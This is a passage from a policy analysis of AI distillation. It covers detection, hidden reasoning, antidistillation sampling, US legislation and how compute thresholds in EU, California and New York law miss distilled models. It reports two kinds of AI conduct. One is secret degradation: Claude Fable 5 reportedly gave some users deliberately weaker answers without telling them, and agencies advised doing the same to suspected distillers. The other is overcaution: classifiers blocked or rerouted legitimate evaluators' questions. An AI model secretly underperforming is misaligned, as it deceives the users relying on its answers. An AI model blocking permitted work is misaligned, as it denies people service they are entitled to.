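Trade-secret law is more promising but untested. The owner of a trade secret has to take reasonable steps to protect it, but providers sell their models' answers to almost anyone. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in favour of sanctions, calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. Hidden reasoning is probably more likely to qualify, since providers take steps to conceal it. The essay suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit better, because the developers used fraudulent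 accounts to get past restrictions. Under either law, prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to trial.

### Keeping developers out

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reports show that this ban doesn't work perfectly. A regional ban that did would leave the student model with none of the teacher's outputs to train on. The ban also shuts out Chinese customers who want Claude for ordinary work.

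Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types most often opened fraudulently. Genuine students, researchers and founders have to pass the same checks.

Providers also look for signs of distillation in their traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers (models trained to sort requests into categories) to recognise attempts to collect reasoning, and other tools to find accounts that act together. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and accounts with the traffic of a large company, though a legitimate start-up whose product suddenly became popular might show all three patterns.

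Detection can't recover the outputs a developer already has, so it has to be fast to be useful. Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of their first attempt at distillation, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. At the average rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba's campaign, an account would have sent about two requests in that time. If Anthropic could ban every account that fast, a campaign of the same size would need millions of accounts.

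Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing helps because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them. However, customers could lose access to several providers because of a mistake by one.

A provider can send suspect requests to a weaker model instead of banning the account. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rerouted suspected distillation requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user, according to the policy quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The student can still learn from the weaker model's answers. Because of the capacity gap, a small student may learn almost as much from them as it would from the stronger model's.

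Fable 5's classifiers caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with distillation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the classifiers sometimes flagged independent evaluators' questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Through the API, a flagged question got no answer unless the evaluator had arranged for another model to take over. In Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to learn which model they had tested. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days.

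### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want reasoning traces more than any other part of a model's output, so several providers now hide or summarise them. Anthropic measured the effect by training models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model trained with the full reasoning scored 80.4%, while the one trained with only summaries of it scored 71.8%, 许 reports.

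The student trained on summaries therefore failed about 44% more problems. That is a serious loss, but its score of 71.8% suggests that summaries and answers can still make good training data. Judging how good would require the student's score before distillation, which the article doesn't give. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a developer from using a teacher to grade its student's attempts.

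Anthropic encrypts the Claude reasoning it returns to API customers. Their software can't read it but has to send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction for accounts created from 31 August 2026. If a customer changes the earlier conversation, the API rejects the request or, if the customer prefers, discards the reasoning. For the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule covers all accounts, including older ones. On most of its recent models, Anthropic also stops one customer's account from using reasoning that Claude produced for another, unless the accounts are linked.

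Many ordinary applications edit earlier messages, for example to save money by shortening a long conversation or to give the model new tools halfway through a task. Their developers had to rewrite that software or accept that Claude would lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this loss can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, and customers pay for those tokens.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that these and other measures cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific version of the claim, that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

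The reduction is probably real, since Anthropic changed its API in ways that any user can check. But it can count only the extraction it detects, so the total would also fall if a distiller had learned to look like an ordinary customer.

Even a 99% reduction could leave a developer with plenty of data to train on. Suppose a campaign as large as Alibaba's alleged one had collected a reasoning trace from each of its 28.8 million exchanges. A 90% cut would leave 2.9 million traces, and a 99% cut would leave 288,000. DeepSeek trained the student models it distilled from R1 on 800,000 examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a student model's mathematics with 1,000. Cuts of this size would hurt developers most in programming and tool use, where they seem to collect far more examples.

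The defences cost Anthropic money too. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. At the $15 per million that Anthropic charged for Sonnet output in 2025, each trillion tokens would be worth up to $15 million, though input tokens cost less. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, to make repeated attempts costly for distillers. Legitimate customers also pay when the system blocks their requests by mistake.

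Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to the least protected model. A provider has little commercial reason to go first, since distillers are paying customers. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct access.

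### Outputs that teach less

Researchers have looked for a way to let customers read a model's reasoning while making that reasoning useless for training other models. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2025. It changes which tokens the teacher model selects when generating text.

The provider doesn't know which student model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, in the student's place. It picks a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters would raise the proxy's loss on that skill fastest. It then keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one whose parameters it has moved a tiny distance ε along g, which makes that copy slightly worse at the skill.

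Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies give every possible token x a probability. The method compares them:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; damaged proxy) − log p(x; original proxy)] / ε

A token with a positive Δ is one that the damaged copy favours. Training a student on such a token should push it in the same harmful direction. The teacher therefore chooses each token with a probability proportional to

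exp(log p(x; teacher) / T + λ × Δ(x))

where T is the usual temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher writes normally.

The table shows an invented example with three possible tokens, T = 1 and λ = 0.1:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to a student | 70% | −5 | 46% |
| Sensible but harmful to a student | 29.9% | +5 | 54% |
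| Nonsense | 0.1% | +5 | 0.2% |

The teacher now picks the harmful token slightly more than half the time. The trace stays readable because the nonsense token's original probability was so low that the teacher still almost never picks it.

The method is practical because it calculates g only once. Each token then needs only two extra passes through the proxy. In the experiments, the proxy had 3 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, generating a token therefore took 26 billion operations instead of 14 billion. With a teacher of 400 billion parameters, the same proxy would increase the number of operations by only 1.5%.

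Savani and colleagues used a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the student. They compared antidistillation sampling with the cruder method of raising the temperature until the teacher's writing became too random to learn from. Raising the temperature made the student worse than it had been before distillation only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect while the teacher still scored 70%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider apparently doesn't have to guess the student's design correctly.

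A defense against distillation can also make the provider's own model noticeably worse for paying customers. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by about 20%. A provider could not sell a frontier model with that loss of accuracy, so it would have to use a much weaker setting or reserve the strong setting for suspicious accounts.

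Later methods try to avoid lowering the teacher's accuracy by changing the trace after the teacher has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with up to ten options per question, which is close to guessing. The teacher's accuracy rose by as much as 34.7%, whereas antidistillation sampling and another earlier method lowered it. It seems unlikely that making a trace less informative made the teacher so much more capable. Some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself or from how final answers were extracted, so the result doesn't show that this defence leaves the teacher's accuracy unharmed.

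The same paper reports that swapping 30 tokens in a trace had little effect on students. The researchers suspect that this was too few, since another of their methods changed more than 100 on average. But changing more of a trace makes it easier for a distiller to notice and discard. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) deals with this by changing only the few sentences that most influence the answer and by taking the likelihood of detection into account. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that a defence should not be judged by the teacher's accuracy alone, because a trace can lead to the right answer and still be unnatural or useless to a customer who reads it.

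*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports the most serious weakness, which is that the protection tends to disappear when the student goes through RL after distillation. Frontier developers use RL on nearly everything they release, so experiments that stop at distillation probably overstate how well these defences would work against Moonshot or Alibaba.

### Altering answers in secret

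In their September advisory, US security agencies recommended that companies improve detection, share intelligence, and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the campaigns less worthwhile. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice to alter responses applies when the provider is highly confident that a user is distilling, and that the provider would not tell the user.

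Secretly returning slightly worse answers has an advantage over blocking an account, because the developer may train on those answers for weeks instead of seeing an error message and abandoning the account. Discovering the bad answers could also make the developer doubt the rest of its data. But the agencies report that Chinese developers already have elaborate ways of checking outputs for such countermeasures.

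The main objection is that an honest customer would have no way to notice a mistake. Suppose a provider receives 500 million legitimate requests a day (an assumed figure) and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the highest error rate that Anthropic reports for its own classifier. Honest customers would then receive 500,000 altered answers a day. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved 640,000 exchanges a day, so even if the system caught all of them, nearly half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. Requiring high confidence before altering an answer would reduce that share but let more distillers through.

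A subtly wrong answer can do more harm than an error message because it can end up in a company's software or a scientist's results. Providers could limit the harm by changing only the reasoning and not the final answer, as the better antidistillation methods try to do.

Anthropic had already drawn criticism for a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The model's safeguards against distillation were visible, but according to its system card (the document describing its testing and safeguards), Claude could also give users a deliberately less effective answer, without telling them, when they asked for help developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics said a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

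Within days, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should drop these restrictions altogether. Three months later, the agencies asked American companies to do something very similar to distillers. The June safeguard affected legitimate researchers by design, whereas the agencies want to target fraud. In both cases, though, customers can't tell from a single answer whether the provider has weakened it.

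### What Washington has done

The federal government has mostly issued warnings and shared information. After the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation in April, it planned to share what it knew with American AI developers and help them coordinate their defences, according to PC Gamer. The September advisory carried out part of that plan.

The Commerce Department has a stronger tool in the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not added any company because of distillation by mid-October 2026. The administration had even loosened its chip policy in January, replacing a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to Chinese commercial buyers with case-by-case review.

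Congress has been more active, though much of the legislation concerns Americans' use of Chinese models. Only the first measure in the table is meant to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Deter foreign developers from distilling American models | Not passed by mid-November |
| H.R. 10670 | Ban federal agencies from using AI from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on it | Introduced on 1 October |
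| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Ban the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, or models derived from them | Still a proposal in mid-October |

*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the first bill should pass because it would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

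Section 1651 is unusual because it counts a model distilled from a restricted model as derived from it. The ban would therefore cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, even if it contained none of DeepSeek's code or parameters. Tests of a finished model often can't identify which model it was distilled from, so the Pentagon would have to rely largely on what suppliers admit.

Congressional committees want to go further. According to ASIS International, a committee called for higher civil and criminal penalties in an April 2026 report, on the grounds that people who steal American technology face too few consequences. In November, after a seven-month joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China recommended penalizing illicit extraction, sharing more information about threats and building an American alternative to Chinese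 open-weight models.

The essay in Just Security sets out the most detailed plan. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then declare a national emergency, stop American cloud companies from renting computing power for training to these three companies, and sanction individual researchers and the resellers who ran fraudulent accounts. If nothing changed, the government would block all of the companies' American assets and dealings. The plan depends on the view that technical defences are only a stopgap, because they impose no real penalty on a company that succeeds.

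Only the sanctions on individuals and resellers aim directly at distillation. The other measures mainly reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use themselves. The tighter export controls that Anthropic requested in July would do the same (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A worse chip shortage might even make distillation more attractive.

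Z.AI's history suggests that putting a company on the Entity List may not stop it from distilling American models. The Commerce Department listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The agencies say it had nonetheless distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026.

### The case against a crackdown

Lambert thinks Chinese developers owe much of their progress to skill in RL. If he is right and distillation contributes only modestly, sanctions would expose the government to the harms of a confrontation with China and hardly change the capability gap.

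Sanctions could be costly. The Just Security essay supports them but warns that China could restrict exports of critical minerals in response, and that the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths itself. Sanctions could also disrupt businesses that have built Chinese models into their products. The House investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the programming tool Cursor, and found that American firms use Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

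A broad law could also hurt American developers who train on other models' text. Olmo 3 relied on distillation, and so do many university projects. Lawmakers could avoid most of this damage by penalising fraudulent access instead of the training method. Such a law wouldn't cover developers who got their data from the public web or bought it legally, which supporters of a crackdown would see as a loophole.

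Zhou reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent. Anthropic's October figures strengthen that argument. The Just Security essay can't reflect them, because it relies on evidence from the first months of the year. If hiding reasoning can cut extraction by 90% or more, and other American companies adopt the same defence, there will be less extraction left for sanctions to prevent.

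The Just Security essay responds to the charge that American companies apply a double standard. It argues that copyright owners can sue the companies in US courts, and that the government's interest in keeping advanced AI away from China's military doesn't depend on how the companies behaved. This is a fair defence of government action, but not of the companies.

### What happened when access narrowed

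MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that it valued a stronger teacher. The switch doesn't show what losing a stronger teacher would do, because MiniMax had gained access to one. Nobody has published a comparison of the model MiniMax trained with one trained on the older Claude's answers.

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to testing whether Chinese developers depend on distillation. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so Chinese developers could not buy its outputs even through ordinary resellers. If they depended on distillation, their models should have been slow to match it. Yet in September, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage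 of security flaws) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

A lag of five months is shorter than the average of seven that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Zhipu had other teachers, however, so the short lag doesn't show that withholding this one made no difference. Fable 5, a public model of the same class, came out in June, although its safeguards diverted many cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models, and the agencies name OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus among Zhipu's sources. The result also covers only one skill, and RL works well on such tasks with or without a teacher because a developer can check success automatically by running the exploit.

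The October defences should eventually provide better evidence, because they affect every developer that used Claude's reasoning. If that reasoning mattered a lot, the gap between American and Chinese models should begin to widen. There are signs of this at Z.AI, where a source told The Business Times that the next flagship is late partly because of better safeguards. But Raschka's December comparison of open-weight and proprietary models put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind.

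It's too early to conclude much from either. Developers can keep training on outputs they collected before October, and a model released in December may have finished most of its training by then. Chip restrictions also threaten Chinese developers, so a delay at Z.AI could come from a shortage of compute. And if American companies hold back their strongest models, public comparisons could show Chinese developers catching up while the true gap grows.

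These developers may still have access to other American models with weaker defences, and they can still distil from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1. A developer cut off from Claude therefore loses only the difference in capability between Claude and the best teacher model it can still use. That difference shrinks each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

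## What compute-based forecasts and legal thresholds miss

Some forecasters expect a developer's models to improve in step with its chips, and several laws regulate only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Both rely mainly on the developer's own compute. A simple model can illustrate how inaccurate distillation might make them, though its settings are invented and haven't been fitted to data.

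### An illustrative model

Suppose that a model's capability depends on its effective compute E, which is the developer's own compute C times the compute multiplier m:

E = C × m

m = (T / C)^(a × s)

T is the teacher's strength, measured as the compute it would take to train an equally good model without a teacher. Access, a, runs from 0 (no outputs) to 1 (as many useful outputs as the developer wants). The share of the teacher's advantage, measured in orders of magnitude, that the student can absorb is s, which also runs from 0 to 1 and is usually higher for larger students. If the teacher is no stronger than a model the developer could train alone, m is 1.

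Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and the follower can use the leader's best model as its teacher. With full access and a student that absorbs 60% of the advantage, the multiplier is 10^0.6, or about 4. The effective gap shrinks from tenfold to 10 / 4 = 2.5-fold, or from 1 order of magnitude to 0.4. The table shows other values of a × s. Its last column assumes that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation of the Chinese developers' lag.

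| a × s | Compute multiplier | Effective gap | Orders of magnitude | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10-fold | 1.0 | 11 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5-fold | 0.7 | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.5-fold | 0.4 | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.25-fold | 0.1 | 1 month |

Controlled experiments suggest that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad skills severalfold, which is consistent with multipliers of 2 and 4. A multiplier of 8 would nearly close a tenfold compute gap, but savings that large have appeared only on narrow benchmarks.

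If access ends, a falls to 0 and the follower's new models face the full tenfold gap, even though its own compute hasn't changed. Its existing models don't get worse. If the multiplier had been 4, the follower would need almost seven months of ordinary progress to train a model as good as its last distilled one. A forecaster who looked only at the follower's chips couldn't explain the stall.

A real cutoff would probably do less damage, because the follower would keep the outputs it had already collected and could turn to another teacher. If the best remaining teacher has a strength of only four times the follower's own compute, the multiplier falls from 4 to 4^0.6, or 2.3, and the effective gap grows to 4.4-fold instead of 10-fold.

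Combining the two equations shows why own compute becomes a worse predictor:

E = C^(1 − a × s) × T^(a × s)

If a × s is 0.6, a tenfold increase in a follower's own compute raises its effective compute by a factor of only 2.5. If the teacher's strength grows fourfold, the follower's effective compute rises by a factor of 2.3, even if the follower's own compute stays the same. Denain's trend, described earlier, gives about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond for each tenfold increase in compute. Among followers that share a teacher, a tenfold difference in their own compute would add only about 5 points. Someone who fitted a trend to those followers alone would greatly underestimate how much compute matters.

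Among other simplifications, the model treats a stronger teacher as always better, but s should fall once the teacher is too far ahead of the student (the capacity gap). It also uses one multiplier for every skill, although students distilled from R1 gained far more in mathematics than in factual recall. The model is mainly useful for showing which quantities a forecaster needs to track separately.

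### When policy changes the relationship

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship fitted to past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, implies that forecasters can't assume the old relationship will hold when they predict a new policy's effects.

Limits on chip exports give a developer more reason to distil because they make its own compute scarcer. Suppose that before the limits, a follower had 20% of the leader's compute and a distillation multiplier of 1.5, which gave it effective compute equal to 30% of the leader's. The limits then halve its own compute to 10% of the leader's. A forecaster who keeps the old multiplier predicts effective compute of 15%, but the follower responds by distilling more, which raises its multiplier to 2.5 and its effective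 compute to 25%.

The limits halved the follower's own compute and left it much more dependent on its teacher, even though an observer might conclude that they hardly worked. If the provider then cut off access, the follower would drop to 10%, well below the original forecast. Forecasts based on relationships fitted to 2025 and early 2026 could now be too high for the same reason, because Chinese developers had easier access to American models' reasoning then than they do today.

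Anthropic's reply that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips is weak as a point about collecting outputs and training on them, as discussed earlier, but stronger as a point about the student's size. A developer with few chips can't pretrain a large student, and small students absorb less. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. In the illustrative model, if a chip shortage forced the follower to use a student with an s of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the multiplier would drop from 4 to 2. The shortage would therefore reduce effective compute through both C and m. How much chip limits achieve depends on whether this effect outweighs the stronger incentive to distil.

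Legal thresholds can change developers' behaviour. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." They argue that narrow counting rules encourage developers to move compute into whatever the rules exempt. If a law counts the compute used to pretrain the student model but not the teacher, a developer close to the threshold has a legal reason to distil as well as a technical one.

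### What compute still predicts

Compute still predicts capability well at the frontier. The leader has no stronger outside model to learn from, so T equals C and the multiplier is 1. The leader's total compute is a better input for forecasts than the compute behind any one product, because the total includes the compute used to train its own teacher models. A large total still doesn't guarantee success, as xAI's Grok 3 showed.

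Compute also limits how many users a developer can serve. The compute needed to generate a token depends on the model's size, not on how it was trained. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can serve about a tenth as many tokens with a model of the same size. Distillation helps if it lets the follower offer a smaller model. With a quarter as many active parameters, the follower could serve about 40% as many tokens as the leader. This limit matters more as customers run large teams of agents, because a developer with a capable model may be unable to run enough copies of it.

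The same holds for RL, in which a model has to generate its own attempts. Generating and training on 5 million attempts of 5,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. A developer with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long. A teacher can reduce the number of attempts needed, though the experiments described earlier suggest the saving varies widely by task.

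Experiments also take compute. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought this effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and that it could eventually widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. A follower that distils a public model gets that model's skills some time after the leader has begun to use them internally.

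The leader's compute helps predict the followers' progress, with a lag. When the leader trains a stronger model and sells access to it, followers get a stronger teacher. In the illustrative model with a × s at 0.6, growth in the leader's compute contributes more to a follower's progress than equally fast growth in the follower's own compute. A forecaster could use the leader's training runs in one year to predict the followers' models in the next, as long as access continues. If every developer's compute grows at the same rate and access stays the same, the lag is constant, and a trend fitted to the followers' own compute would forecast well for years, until one of those conditions changed.

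### Better inputs for a forecast

A forecaster can improve on own compute by adding what is known about the teacher:

| Input | What it helps predict | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's release date | The earliest date a student could benefit | Anyone |
| Teacher's availability: public, restricted or internal | The strongest teacher the follower can use | Mostly anyone |
| Form of the outputs: full reasoning, summaries or answers | How much each output teaches | Any customer |
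| Volume of outputs obtained | How broad the training data could be | The provider, in part |
| Best open-weight model | The teacher left if access ends | Anyone |
| Student's size and the amount of RL | How much the student can absorb and build on | Its developer, sometimes others |

Release dates are useful because followers can react to a new model within a day, as MiniMax did. The delay before a follower's next gain may therefore depend more on the time needed for data collection and post-training than on when it notices the new teacher. Release dates also rule out most of the models that US agencies said had taught the original V3 and R1.

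A follower can learn only from models it can access. Suppose the leader's best public model has a strength of ten times the follower's own compute, and its best internal model forty times. With a × s at 0.6, distilling from the public model leaves the follower 2.5-fold behind that model and tenfold behind the internal one. Public benchmarks would show only the 2.5-fold gap.

The volume of outputs is the hardest input for a forecaster to use. Providers only occasionally publish figures, which count exchanges rather than tokens and cover only the traffic they detect. Extra outputs also bring diminishing returns, so a forecaster might do best to treat volume as a rough category, such as a few thousand examples for one skill or billions of tokens across many.

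Because access to stronger models is uncertain, it makes sense to forecast several cases instead of extending one trend. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the follower keeps a multiplier of 4, a 30% chance that better defences reduce it to 2 and a 20% chance that access ends. With the tenfold gap above, the expected lag is just under seven months, but the three cases range from about four months to eleven, and that range is more useful to a policymaker than the average. News about access should also change the forecast, because a provider's decision to hide its model's reasoning could alter the lag as much as a large new data centre would.

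### How three laws count a distilled model

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have set compute thresholds for the models that worry them most. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, states that such thresholds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk, but distillation makes that standard harder to meet.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

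The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a developer should count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. They make no exception for text bought from a rival. They allow an error of 30% in the total, but a buyer may not know the teacher's size even that accurately. The developer can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

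The European law can also cover a model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model also counts as posing systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A distilled model that met this standard would be covered however little compute its developer had used. For now, however, only compute triggers the duty to notify the Commission, so officials might have to discover such a model themselves or hear of it from the Act's scientific panel.

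A separate rule applies to developers that modify someone else's model. The Commission treats them as the new model's provider if the modification changes the model significantly. One sign it suggests is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Distillation can fall far below this threshold and still make what most people would call a significant change. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's text took less than a thousandth of the model's pretraining compute, yet the student far outscored Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base model in mathematics.

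California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. A regulator could argue that generating the training data is part of training, but the law doesn't settle the question, and nothing in it suggests counting the compute used to train the teacher model.

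California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. In its findings, the legislature did acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition.

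Cooley reports that New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and that it copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The first version also had a distillation clause, which the legislature removed in March 2026. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the clause applied only to student models smaller than their teachers, and only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

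Michelle Lopes Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that an Illinois law and a draft federal bill use California's threshold.

### One student under all three laws

A hypothetical developer trains a student with 100 billion active parameters, using a rival's model with 800 billion as the teacher. It buys 200 billion tokens of the teacher's text, keeps the best 100 billion for training, and then adds RL. It doesn't publish the text.

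| Step | FLOP | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain the student on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | counted | counted |
| Teacher writes 200 billion tokens | 3.2 × 10²³ | counted | unclear |
| Student trains on 100 billion of them | 6 × 10²² | counted | counted |
| Student's RL (assumed) | 4 × 10²³ | counted | counted |
| Train the teacher on 25 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | not counted | not counted |
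| **Total counted** | | **9.2 × 10²⁴** | **8.9 to 9.2 × 10²⁴** |
| **Threshold** | | **10²⁵** | **10²⁶** |

The student is below all three thresholds. If its multiplier is 4, it performs like a model trained without a teacher on about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold. The Commission could still bring it under the stricter rules, but only if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A student that was some way behind its teacher might not meet that condition.

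California and New York would have no such power. But their thresholds are so high that this student would still be below them if they counted effective compute, because it would need a multiplier of about 11 to match a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own and gained the same multiplier of 4 would reach the equivalent of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European law would presume that model to be risky, but neither state would treat it as a frontier model.

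In general, a threshold misses students whose own compute is below the threshold but more than the threshold divided by their multiplier:

| Compute multiplier | Missed at a threshold of 10²⁵ | Missed at a threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 8 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |

New York's original clause might not have covered the hypothetical student model either. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Sonnet output in 2025, the teacher's text would cost $3 million. Training on half of it would add roughly $125,000, if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second and cost $3 an hour. The total is below the $5 million minimum, even if the price of the text counts as a compute cost. If it does count, the same student would have been over the minimum at $25 per million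 tokens. A student as large as its teacher would not have been covered at any price, because the clause applied only to models smaller than their teachers.

### The trouble with the alternatives

A legislature could count the teacher's training compute toward the student model's total. For the hypothetical student here, that total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above every threshold. But a tiny model fine-tuned on a thousand of the same teacher's answers would also exceed them, so the law would cover many harmless projects.

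Casper and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which a developer would count everything it does or buys to make a model, including the training of its own teacher and an estimate for queries to other companies' models. It could leave out free public resources, except perhaps those it had released itself in the previous six months. That exception would stop a developer from publishing its teacher's text just to avoid counting it, which the European guidelines seem to permit. But a developer that used a rival's model as the teacher would still count only its queries to that model, so the invented developer's total would stay at 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

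Lowering the thresholds would cover more distilled models, but also many ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Dividing that threshold by four to allow for distillation would extend it to ordinary models trained with as little as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasts like this one count models by their own compute, so they don't predict how many will have the capabilities the threshold is meant to represent.

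Maldonado would replace fixed thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would update regularly. This addresses distillation directly, because a capability test gives the same result however the model acquired the ability. But it loses some of the advantages of using compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas officials can test capabilities only once a model exists. California's own criteria for revising its definition favour measures that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

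Regulators can combine the two measures, as the European law does, by using compute to trigger automatic duties and capability tests to catch the exceptions. To find those exceptions, officials would need to know which models below the threshold had a strong teacher. They could require developers to disclose any outside teacher and roughly how much of its text they used, but a developer that had obtained the text through fraudulent accounts would have a strong incentive to omit it.
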